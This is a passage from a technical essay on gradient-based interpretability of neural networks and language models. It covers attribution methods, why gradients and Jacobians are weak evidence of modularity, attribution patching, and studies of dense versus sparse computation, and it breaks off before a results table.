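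- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself. A longer $y$ makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, so this measures influence on the model's confidence.

Semantic Scope relies on a single logit, so it is vulnerable to the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret describe. Fisher Scope avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the direction, unchanged.

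To check the scores, Liu and colleagues zeroed the vectors of the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest influence and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on one long-context task and one translation task. For the smallest LLaMA model on the long-context task, a combined measure of the fall was 0.26 when tokens were chosen at random, 1.10 with Integrated Gradients, 1.28 with gradient times input and 1.32 with Fisher Scope. Fisher Scope matched or beat these older methods in all twelve combinations of model and task.

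Its lead over gradient times input was usually small, much smaller than the gap between any of the gradient methods and random choice. So the slopes at one point do help predict the effect of a change as large as removing tokens. The test is imperfect because a prompt with zeros in place of some tokens is unlike anything in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues also caution that the first tokens of a prompt can get high scores regardless of their meaning, because many models direct spare attention to them.

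### Testing a hypothesis and choosing interventions

Most of the failures above come from treating a heatmap as a full account of why a network gave its answer. Gradients are more dependable for testing a specific claim. If a developer says a model ignores an applicant's age, a single nonzero derivative with respect to age disproves the claim. A zero derivative wouldn't confirm it, as the saturated savings example shows, but the analyst could then try other applicants or larger changes in age.

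Liu and colleagues tested a hypothesis of this kind about forecasting. Language models can continue a series of numbers, and other researchers had conjectured that they do so by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent one and copying what came next. If so, the matching stretches should strongly influence the forecast. Temperature Scope showed this influence for a chaotic series with recurring patterns. For a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, the more recent numbers mattered most. These scores count as evidence for the conjecture because they could have contradicted it, though other mechanisms might produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to change the numbers that followed a matching stretch and see whether the forecast changes with them.

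Gradients can also help an analyst decide which interventions to try. Removing each token in a 1,000-token prompt, one at a time, takes 1,000 extra runs. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the backward pass that scores all the tokens took 0.027 seconds, less than half the time of a forward run. The analyst could use those scores to pick the top 50 tokens and remove them one at a time, which takes only 50 runs. It makes sense to remove some low-scoring tokens too, alone and in groups, because a token's gradient can be close to zero if its effect has saturated or if it matters only in combination with others.

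## Why gradients are weak evidence that a network is modular

Analysts can take gradients with respect to a network's internal parts as well as its inputs. Large gradients for a few attention heads are only weak evidence that those heads form a module, and how weak depends on what "modular" means.

### Three claims about modularity

People who call a network modular may be making any of three claims:

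- **The wiring forms clusters.** The units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. An analyst can check this from the weights alone, without running the network.
- **The parts compute separately.** The effect of one part depends little on what the others are doing. Checking this means changing the parts, alone and together, and comparing the results.
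- **The parts have nameable jobs.** A person can describe what a part does, and the description correctly predicts how the part behaves on new inputs.

One of these claims can be true of a network without the others being true. A random network made of two halves with no connections between them has clustered wiring, and its halves compute separately, but neither half necessarily does anything a person could describe. A unit that averages all the pixels of an image does something a person could describe, but its wiring has no clusters.

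Clustered wiring doesn't guarantee separate computation either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network can have moderately clustered wiring and almost no separation of function. Only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured separation. This makes sense because one connection can carry a lot of influence. In PARITY, for example, each half of the inputs affects the answer through a single bit, which can reverse the answer.

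A gradient is most relevant to the claim that the parts compute separately. But it measures only how strong each part's effect is at one input, and whether the parts are separate depends on whether that effect changes when the other parts change.

### Different functions with the same gradient

The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both have gradient $(1,1)$ at the input $(1,1)$, since the gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$. But only the sum splits into a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Raising the inputs from 1 to 2, separately and together, gives a four-way difference $D$ of $4-3-3+2=0$ for the sum and $4-2-2+1=1$ for the product. $D$ is zero when two inputs don't interact.

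The same thing can happen with any function $f$ at any input $(a_1, a_2)$. Add the term

$$c\,(x_1-a_1)(x_2-a_2).$$

This term and both of its slopes are zero at $(a_1,a_2)$, so adding it leaves the output and the gradient there unchanged. But everywhere it adds $c$ to the mixed second derivative, which measures interaction, and $c$ can be any number. The gradient at a single point is therefore compatible with any amount of interaction.

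Gradients at more inputs help, but no finite number of them can establish that a network is modular without a further assumption. If the first coordinates of the sampled inputs are $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, adding $c\,x_2(x_1-p_1)^2\cdots(x_1-p_m)^2$ to the network's function leaves the output and gradient unchanged at all $m$ inputs but adds an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. An analyst who knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change can rule out strong interactions of this kind by sampling inputs close together.

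### Choosing the basis afterwards

The Jacobian of a network with several outputs seems to offer better evidence. If its rows and columns can be sorted into blocks, with zeros everywhere else, then each group of outputs responds only to its own group of inputs, at least at the point where the Jacobian was computed.

However, if the analyst may choose the bases after seeing the Jacobian, every Jacobian has this structure. Any matrix $J$ has a singular value decomposition,

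$$J = U S V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are rotations, possibly combined with reflections, and $S$ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the analyst describes the inputs by $V^\top x$ and the outputs by $U^\top y$, the Jacobian becomes $U^\top J V = S$. Each new output now responds to at most one new input. This works even for a matrix of random numbers.

For the hidden layer of the toy network at $(2,1)$, the Jacobian has no zeros in the original basis. The decomposition mixes the inputs into $0.957x_1+0.290x_2$ and $-0.290x_1+0.957x_2$, mixes the hidden units in a similar way, and gives the matrix on the left. At $(1,2)$, where the second hidden unit is off, the same bases give the matrix on the right:

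$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.30 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.30 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2.11 & 0.36 \\ 0.64 & 0.11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The apparent separation is gone, but this layer does separate in another basis. If we describe the inputs by $u_1 = 2x_1+x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1-x_2$, the hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2)$, and the Jacobian is diagonal wherever it exists. Looking only at $(2,1)$, we could not tell this real separation from the accidental one.

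Jacobians from two inputs may not be enough to show modularity either, because an analyst can often find a pair of bases that makes both diagonal if the new axes don't have to be at right angles. A third input's Jacobian usually won't be diagonal in those bases.

A stronger test is to fix the basis and the groups in advance, then look for the same blocks at many inputs that weren't used to choose them. If the entries outside the blocks were zero throughout a box of inputs, that would prove separation on that box, because an output can't change along a direction in which its slope is always zero. In practice, the entries are small rather than zero and the analyst has only a sample of inputs, so the analyst also needs to intervene. This can be done by changing one part by as much as it normally varies, with the other parts at several settings, and checking that its effect stays the same. Showing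 what the part does would still take separate evidence.

### Mirage regimes

In *Modular Jets for Supervised Pipelines*, Sanyal (2025) asks when measured slopes can distinguish two decompositions of a model. Sanyal treats a model as a chain of modules, makes many small changes to the input, records how each module's output changes and fits a matrix to the results. A module's "jet" is this estimated Jacobian together with the module's output at the starting input. A model is in a "mirage regime" if another decomposition gives practically the same outputs and jets on every input tried. The measurements then give no reason to prefer either decomposition.

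Sanyal proves that the outputs of a model with two linear steps aren't enough on their own to determine its decomposition. Suppose the first step computes $r$ hidden values, $Hx$, and the second computes a weighted sum of them, $w^\top Hx$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $H$ with $QH$ and $w^\top$ with $w^\top Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. For example, a model that computes $x_1+x_2$ could hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate hidden units and add them, or it could hold $x_1+x_2$ in one unit and $x_1-x_2$ in the other, and give the second unit zero weight.

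We can tell which version the model uses by reading its hidden values, since only one $H$ produces them, but this requires comparing the hidden units in a fixed basis. Under Sanyal's general definition of a mirage, a linear relabelling of the hidden values is a trivial difference. If we allow such relabelling here, all the versions again count as the same decomposition.

Sanyal also compared small trained models. One experiment, on linear regression, checked that the method recovers known coefficients. The other three compared pairs of models with similar test errors. Similarity here means how closely the input directions that two modules respond to line up, from 0 to 1. Sanyal measured it with random changes to the input and with changes restricted to the few directions along which the data vary most:

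| Models compared | Test errors | Similarity, random changes | Similarity, restricted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deep regression networks | 0.0150 and 0.0221 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Classifier that first reduces 20 inputs to 3, and one that doesn't | 13.3% and 13.7% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Digit classifier that first reduces 64 pixels to 10 numbers, and a small neural network | About 11% each | 0.65 | 1.00 |

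In the first comparison, one network's middle layer typically responded to three input directions, and the other's to one or two. This difference didn't show up in the test errors.

The two scores of 1.00 are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. If every change lies within ten directions, the fitted matrices can respond only to those ten, so any two modules that respond to all of them get a perfect score. The same effect probably explains why the digit models scored 1.00 when Sanyal used only eight random changes, but 0.63 with 64. A narrow set of test inputs can therefore create false similarity by itself. Sanyal claims no guarantees beyond the linear case, where a single Jacobian describes the model everywhere.

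### Redundant parts

Even at realistic inputs, a part's gradient can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small Transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers and tested them on longer lists. Each four-layer model had 20 components, made up of 16 attention heads and four fully connected blocks. Ye scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to some of its weights. Unlike an input gradient, this score measures sensitivity to changes in the weights. Ye then replaced each component's output with its average and recorded how far accuracy fell.

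For reversal, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the average was only 0.27, and the correlations ranged from $-0.18$ to $0.64$ across ten training runs. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave similar results.

Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by the effect of removing it, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. In the sorting models, most of the attention heads that were Bloats were in the second layer, and most that were Heroes were in the last. The typical gradient was about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a head's position may explain part of its rank by gradient.

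The Bloats did contribute to accuracy, however. In the sorting models, removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from a single component. There were about 3.5 Bloats per model among the attention heads. If those were the ones removed, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would still be about four times as large.

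Redundancy can produce this pattern. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score is above 0.5. The score has a slope of 1 with respect to each head's output. Removing either head leaves a score of 1 and a correct answer, but removing both leaves 0 and a wrong answer. Removing one head at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, even though the model needs at least one of them.

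In such a case the gradient is arguably the better guide. When Ye removed the two most extreme Bloats from each sorting model, accuracy fell by 25 points on average, compared with 14 points for the two most extreme Heroes. For reversal, removing the Bloats lowered accuracy by 10 points and removing the Heroes lowered it by 36. The gradient ranked individual effects on sorting poorly, but it may have correctly indicated that the Bloats mattered as a group. Redundancy could explain the joint damage, but removing several components at once could also have put the models into states that never occurred in training. Ye leaves open whether the same pattern occurs in large pre-trained language models.

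Redundancy can also make two kinds of intervention give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that replacing any one part's value with its value on another prompt can reverse a decision even when removing any one part can't. For example, suppose two parts each contribute 0.5 to a score, and a positive score means "yes". Removing one part leaves 0.5, so the answer stays "yes". If the same part contributes $-1$ on a prompt with the opposite answer, copying in that value gives a score of $-0.5$, and the answer becomes "no".

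### Several circuits can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests for circuits pick out a single explanation. These tests are stricter than a gradient ranking. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. A circuit passed if it still gave the right answer on all the test data after they deleted the rest of the network.

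They found 85 circuits that passed. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates that matched the units' activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each could be running. To pass the intervention test, changing a group of units had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

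The totals overstate how independent these explanations are. Only three connections lead to the network's output, so at most three of the 85 circuits could be entirely separate from one another, and most must share connections. But the interpretations still conflict, because they assign different intermediate steps to the same network.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced that number, presumably because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Méloux and colleagues point out that large language models are very different from these networks and may not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears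 with size should show why.

They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or steer a model, any explanation that lets us do so reliably may be good enough. But such an explanation isn't enough to certify that an ability has been removed, because another circuit may still produce that ability.

### Clusters of weights and clusters of units

Other researchers have looked for modules by clustering. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used only the weights. It treated each unit as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value, and an algorithm then divided the units into four groups with as little strength as possible between them. The score for a division is

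$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{\text{strength of the links leaving group } i}{\text{total link strength of the units in group } i}.$$

Dividing this score by four therefore gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group. For digit classifiers with 90% of their weights removed, the score averaged 2.00, compared with 2.04 after the weights in each layer were randomly shuffled. Seven of the ten networks scored lower than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the difference was unlikely to be chance. But about half of the link strength still crossed between groups, and the paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic".

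Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, a later paper that replaced that one, found that large image classifiers were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. They also designed a task that seemed to call for modules, in which each picture contains two digits and the label is the last digit of their sum. Networks trained on this task were more clustered than networks trained on pictures of two matching digits when each was compared with its shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms.

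Evidence from link strengths describes a network's wiring, which can change without changing what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. But it changes the strengths of the links, so it can change which units appear to belong together.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead grouped units by their behaviour in 249 fully connected digit classifiers. Two units are similar on their "upstream" measures if they respond to the inputs in similar ways, and on their "downstream" measures if they affect the output in similar ways. One of the upstream measures uses the Jacobian from the inputs to the hidden layer, and one of the downstream measures uses the Jacobian from the hidden layer to the outputs.

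The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures. But there was little agreement between the two kinds. Four hidden units are enough to show how this can happen:

$$h_1 = x_1,\quad h_2 = x_1,\quad h_3 = x_2,\quad h_4 = x_2, \qquad y_1 = h_1+h_3,\quad y_2 = h_2+h_4.$$

Grouping the hidden units by their inputs gives the pairs $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3,h_4\}$, while grouping them by their effects on the outputs gives $\{h_1,h_3\}$ and $\{h_2,h_4\}$. Both groupings correctly describe the Jacobians, so "the modules in the Jacobian" has no single meaning even in a linear network, where the Jacobians are the same at every input.

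Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Lange and colleagues' modularity score more than any other method they tried. They had expected it to lower the score by spreading each function over many units. But dropout had made units into near-copies of one another, and near-copies form tight clusters. They note that this kind of clustering has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. A high score can therefore reflect redundancy, which also makes the results of removing a single unit misleading.

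### The best case for gradients

The strongest support for gradients comes from research on circuits in language models, where they often predict the effects of real interventions well. The standard intervention is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a swapped name, and copy one component's activity from one run into the other. If $a$ is the component's activity, $\delta$ is the change and $M$ is a score computed from the output, the true effect is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient:

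$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Real patching takes an extra run for each component, whereas two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all of them.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out. Averaged over the tasks, ranking connections by their estimated effects recovered the known circuits better than the method of Conmy and colleagues, which actually patches connections one at a time. But estimates can put most of the important connections near the top and still be wrong about the sizes of their effects. In a small model where the researchers compared estimated and true effects directly, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large.

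The most detailed comparison so far is by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, who tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activity. The correction can be made in one step or in several smaller ones:

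| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On the name task, the gradient identified 95% of the 20 heads in GPT-2 that mattered most according to actual patching. But its estimates for individual heads could be far off. One head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by its estimated effect. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to curvature in the component itself, which explains why corrections based only on the component don't work well.

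Attention is one source of such errors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. If a patch raises that score by 7, the gradient predicts a new weight of 0.008, but the actual weight is about 0.52.

The errors also have patterns that make them easier to correct. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show that a few components can account for most of the error, and that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They actually patched a small sample of components and used the typical error in the sample to adjust the other estimates. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch the components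 with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable, cutting the error in average effects by at least 75% on a factual task but raising it by 52% on the name task in one model.

The estimates' reliability can vary greatly even between models built for the same purpose. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates closely tracked the true effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. An analyst therefore has to check some estimates by real patching before relying on the rest.

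Even perfect estimates would describe only the effect of changing one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects don't show that a circuit works as a whole. The effect of patching two components together also depends on the mixed second derivatives between them, which are missing from both the gradient and the second-order correction. Calculating these for every pair takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. But 20 shortlisted heads form only 190 pairs, few enough to patch directly. If the joint effect of heads from two proposed modules stays close to the sum of their separate effects across many different prompts, the analyst has direct evidence that the two modules compute separately on that task. To show that they are separate from the rest of the model, the analyst would have to test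 pairs that include heads outside the shortlist.

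## How dense trained networks turn out to be when measured

In a random network, the gradient is spread across nearly every input, and how far training changes this has to be measured. Most studies of trained networks count internal parts, such as connections or neurons, rather than inputs. Some find that a model needs most of its connections, while others find that a few hundred neurons are enough. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different parts and aim to preserve different amounts of the model's behaviour.

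### Evidence of dense computation

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They treated a model reading a text as a graph. Each node is the vector at one position in one layer, and each edge carries a vector that the model adds to the next node. An edge can carry what one attention head moves from one token to another, the output of a fully connected block, or the earlier vector unchanged. In a model with 32 heads, the last token of a 20-token text has 643 incoming edges per layer, 640 of them from attention heads.

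To find a smaller graph that does the same work, Kervadec and colleagues start at the final node and trace backwards, keeping only edges whose vectors exceed a threshold size. They set the other edges to zero, run the model and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. Their measure of error is the total variation distance,

$$\delta = \frac12\sum_{v}\left|P_{\text{full}}(v) - P_{\text{small}}(v)\right|,$$

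where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap at all.

The test covered 15 thresholds for each of 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, which averaged about 20 words. In all 13 models, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the graph grew, with no sharp drop. If a small core of edges accounted for most of the computation, the error would have dropped steeply and then leveled off. In OLMo2-7B, graphs with about 30% of the edges could usually recover the most likely next token, but they matched at most the top 20% of the probability.

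The area under the error curve gives each text a density score. The score is 0.5 if the error falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, and 0.025 if it falls in a straight line to 0 with only 5% of the edges. Most scores were near the middle of the range, but they varied a lot between texts. One fragment ending with the word "Then", which almost anything could follow, scored 0.8 in OLMo2-7B.

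Texts that produced dense computation in one model tended to do so in others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Computation was denser for rarer words. In three of the five models tested for the effect of position, density fell as the text went on. Density correlated weakly with the model's uncertainty about the next token (0.06 to 0.28).

These scores don't measure how many inputs matter, because a graph with 30% of its edges can still connect every token to the output. They also can't detect sparsity inside a fully connected block, since the whole block counts as one edge at each position.

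The method may overstate density as well. A large vector can point in a direction that has no effect on later layers, and a small one can change the answer, so a better way of choosing edges might reach the same error with fewer of them. The chosen edges did work better than random graphs of the same size, but that is a weak test. Setting edges to zero can also make them look more important than they are. If an edge adds 5 to some score on every input, setting it to zero changes the score by 5, although replacing it with its average would change nothing. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their curve is best read as an upper limit on the number of edges a model needs for a given error.

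### A few hundred neurons for one task

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied one narrow skill in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and reached a very different result. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and recorded a score $m$, the difference between its logits for the right verb form ("are") and the wrong one ("is").

They ranked the hidden units of the fully connected blocks by their estimated effect on this score. They then kept the top few and replaced every other unit with its average over the dataset. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

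$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})},$$

so a value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's whole preference. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, averaged over four types of sentence. Replacing only those 200 also removed nearly all of the preference. The model has about 459,000 of these neurons at each position.

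Many researchers had believed that individual neurons were a poor basis for finding small circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this belief partly to earlier studies' use of the entries of a block's output vector, each of which mixes many hidden units. Switching to the hidden units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The hidden units' axes have a special role, which the output's axes lack, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately.

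The number of neurons needed also depended on the method used to rank them. Integrated Gradients, with ten backward passes, needed more neurons than RelP, which uses only one backward pass. RelP treats attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants when it computes the gradient. Arora and colleagues used this simplification only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

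A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and ranked the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections, or around 100 per neuron, to get above 80% faithfulness. Even then, nearly a fifth of the preference could still be missing.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Turning the groups up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked part of the circuit, and they say that reasonably complete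 circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks, such as translating a word from English to French. Adjusting between 1 and 64 attention-head neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was typically enough to make a model do the task without examples in its prompt. The results often, but not always, matched those from a prompt with ten examples.

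This shows that a few neurons can trigger a skill, but the model may need many more to carry it out. The neurons also interact. Some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated benefit on the translation task made the correct answer less likely when Ernst and colleagues changed each one by itself. The best strength for one neuron could depend on the setting of another.

### Why both results can be right

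The two main studies differ in almost every choice that affects the count:

| | Kervadec and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts counted | Edges between positions and layers | Hidden units in fully connected blocks |
| Ranked by | Size of the vector carried | Estimated effect on the score |
| Removed parts become | Zero | Their average over the dataset |
| Behaviour to preserve | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Difference between two logits |

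The last row makes a large difference. Suppose the full model gives "is" a probability of 50%, "are" 5%, and all other tokens together 45%. A circuit that gives them 10%, 1% and 89% has the same logit difference, and therefore perfect faithfulness, because "is" is ten times as likely as "are" in both cases. But its total variation distance from the full model is at least 0.44, so it would be a poor substitute for that model in generating text.

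Using averages narrows the task further. The test sentences follow a few templates, so a neuron's average activity retains whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore account only for how the model tells singular from plural when given that shared information.

These two studies differ in all of these choices at once, so we can't tell how much each choice contributes. A more direct comparison would rank neurons by their estimated effects, keep the top ones and replace the rest with averages, but measure the error in the full set of probabilities on ordinary text. Kervadec and colleagues recommend general tests of this kind for circuits. They also point out that high density may partly reflect redundancy, so a small circuit may be only one of several that can do the same job.

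### Sparser descriptions in a learned basis

A layer can be described by its neurons or by a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses the layer's vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers can train one autoencoder on the input of a fully connected block and another on its output, but each active output feature may still depend on every active input feature.

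Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two together so that the connections become sparse as well. They minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

with each squared error averaged over the vector's entries. Here $x$ and $y$ are the block's input and output, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the autoencoders' reconstructions of them, and $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. The first two terms reward accuracy and the third penalises connections. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

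With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But Farnik and colleagues allow only $k = 32$ active features on each side, so at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries can be nonzero, which makes the method computationally practical. In a timing test on a small model, training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary autoencoder.

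The method was tested on three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Far fewer of the 1,024 entries exceeded a given threshold than with ordinary autoencoders, and the features were about as easy to interpret. Ordinary autoencoders already lose some information in reconstruction, and this method lost slightly more.

Derivatives can be misleading when a function is curved, but Farnik and colleagues found that the map from input features to output features was close to linear. A small derivative therefore usually meant a weak connection for larger changes too. Their method describes one fully connected block at a time, so it leaves out attention and the links between layers.

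Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for sparsity in the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

each of which reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. A remainder term makes the sum exact. They train these parts so that each input needs as few of them as possible, and so that switching off the others, partly or completely, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

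In the toy network from earlier, one part of the first weight matrix can compute $2x_1+x_2$ for the first hidden unit, and another can compute $x_1-x_2$ for the second. At the input $(2,1)$, the output depends on both parts. At $(1,2)$, the second hidden unit is off, so weakening or removing the second part doesn't change the output.

The method has to work for any combination of removals. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would miss the effect of these two. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for those that change the output most.

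They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For a given number of active parts, it reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately than transcoders, which imitate a layer using a wider, sparser one, though using fewer parts still increased the error. Many of the parts in attention layers spanned several heads, so a single head is not always the right unit to study. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the parts involved in predicting emotions and changed the model's behaviour as they intended. The model is tiny by current standards, and the method has not yet been shown to work as well on large ones.

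### An exact linear description of one output

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, describes a model's whole calculation for one prompt with one matrix per token. Many operations in a language model multiply a vector by factors that depend on the input. Golden holds those factors fixed at the values they take for a given prompt, including attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers. The output vector then becomes a sum of matrix products,

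$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $J_i^{+}$ is its matrix, which Golden calls a detached Jacobian. The relative error is below $10^{-13}$, which is close to the limit of the computer's precision.

These matrices appear to use very few directions. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

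Both the tiny error and the low rank need careful interpretation. For any nonzero vector $x$ and any vector $y$, the rank-one matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$, so reproducing a single output with few directions is easy in itself. Golden's matrices are more informative than such a matrix because they come from the model's own operations. But stable rank is barely affected by small singular values. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the stable rank is 1.01, although the small values add up to as much as the large one. The effective rank defined earlier would be about 4.

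A detached Jacobian also differs from the true Jacobian, because fixing the factors removes part of the model's response to a change in its input. Swish, which some language models use in place of ReLU, shows how large the difference can be. It multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. At $x=-2$ the factor is about 0.119 and the output is $-0.238$. With the factor fixed, raising $x$ would raise the output at a rate of 0.119. The output actually falls at a rate of 0.091, because the factor changes too.

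Golden acknowledges that a detached Jacobian is accurate only for the prompt that produced it, and can be very different for a nearby input. It describes how the model assembled one output, but doesn't show how many directions would matter if the input changed. The Jacobian still seems to capture some of the output's meaning. In a pilot test, Golden took the Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and used it to alter how the model processed the prompt "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge.

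### Comparing trained and untrained networks

An analyst who chooses a basis after seeing a single Jacobian can always make it diagonal, so sparsity in a new basis might come from the method rather than the network. This is less of a risk for Farnik and colleagues because the same two dictionaries have to work for every token. When they applied their method to Transformers with random weights as a control, the Jacobians were much less sparse than those from trained models. Training therefore creates structure that makes a sparse description possible, and the sparsity penalty can't produce the same result in every network.

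A related line of research measures how Jacobians change during training without looking for a new basis. It uses minors, which are determinants of small blocks of the Jacobian. At $(2,1)$, the hidden layer of the toy network has the Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose only 2-by-2 minor is $2 \times (-1) - 1 \times 1 = -3$. At $(1,2)$ the second row is zero, so this minor is zero too. A 2-by-2 minor is nonzero only if two hidden units respond to two inputs in genuinely different ways. Freedman and Mulligan proposed in 2025 that training makes a few minors much larger than the rest.

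Fernández and colleagues tested this on small networks that learn the function $\sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)\sin(\pi x_3)$. The network with 32 hidden units explained 93% of the variance in new data after training. They report the square root of the participation ratio as defined earlier. Converting their averages gives these effective counts:

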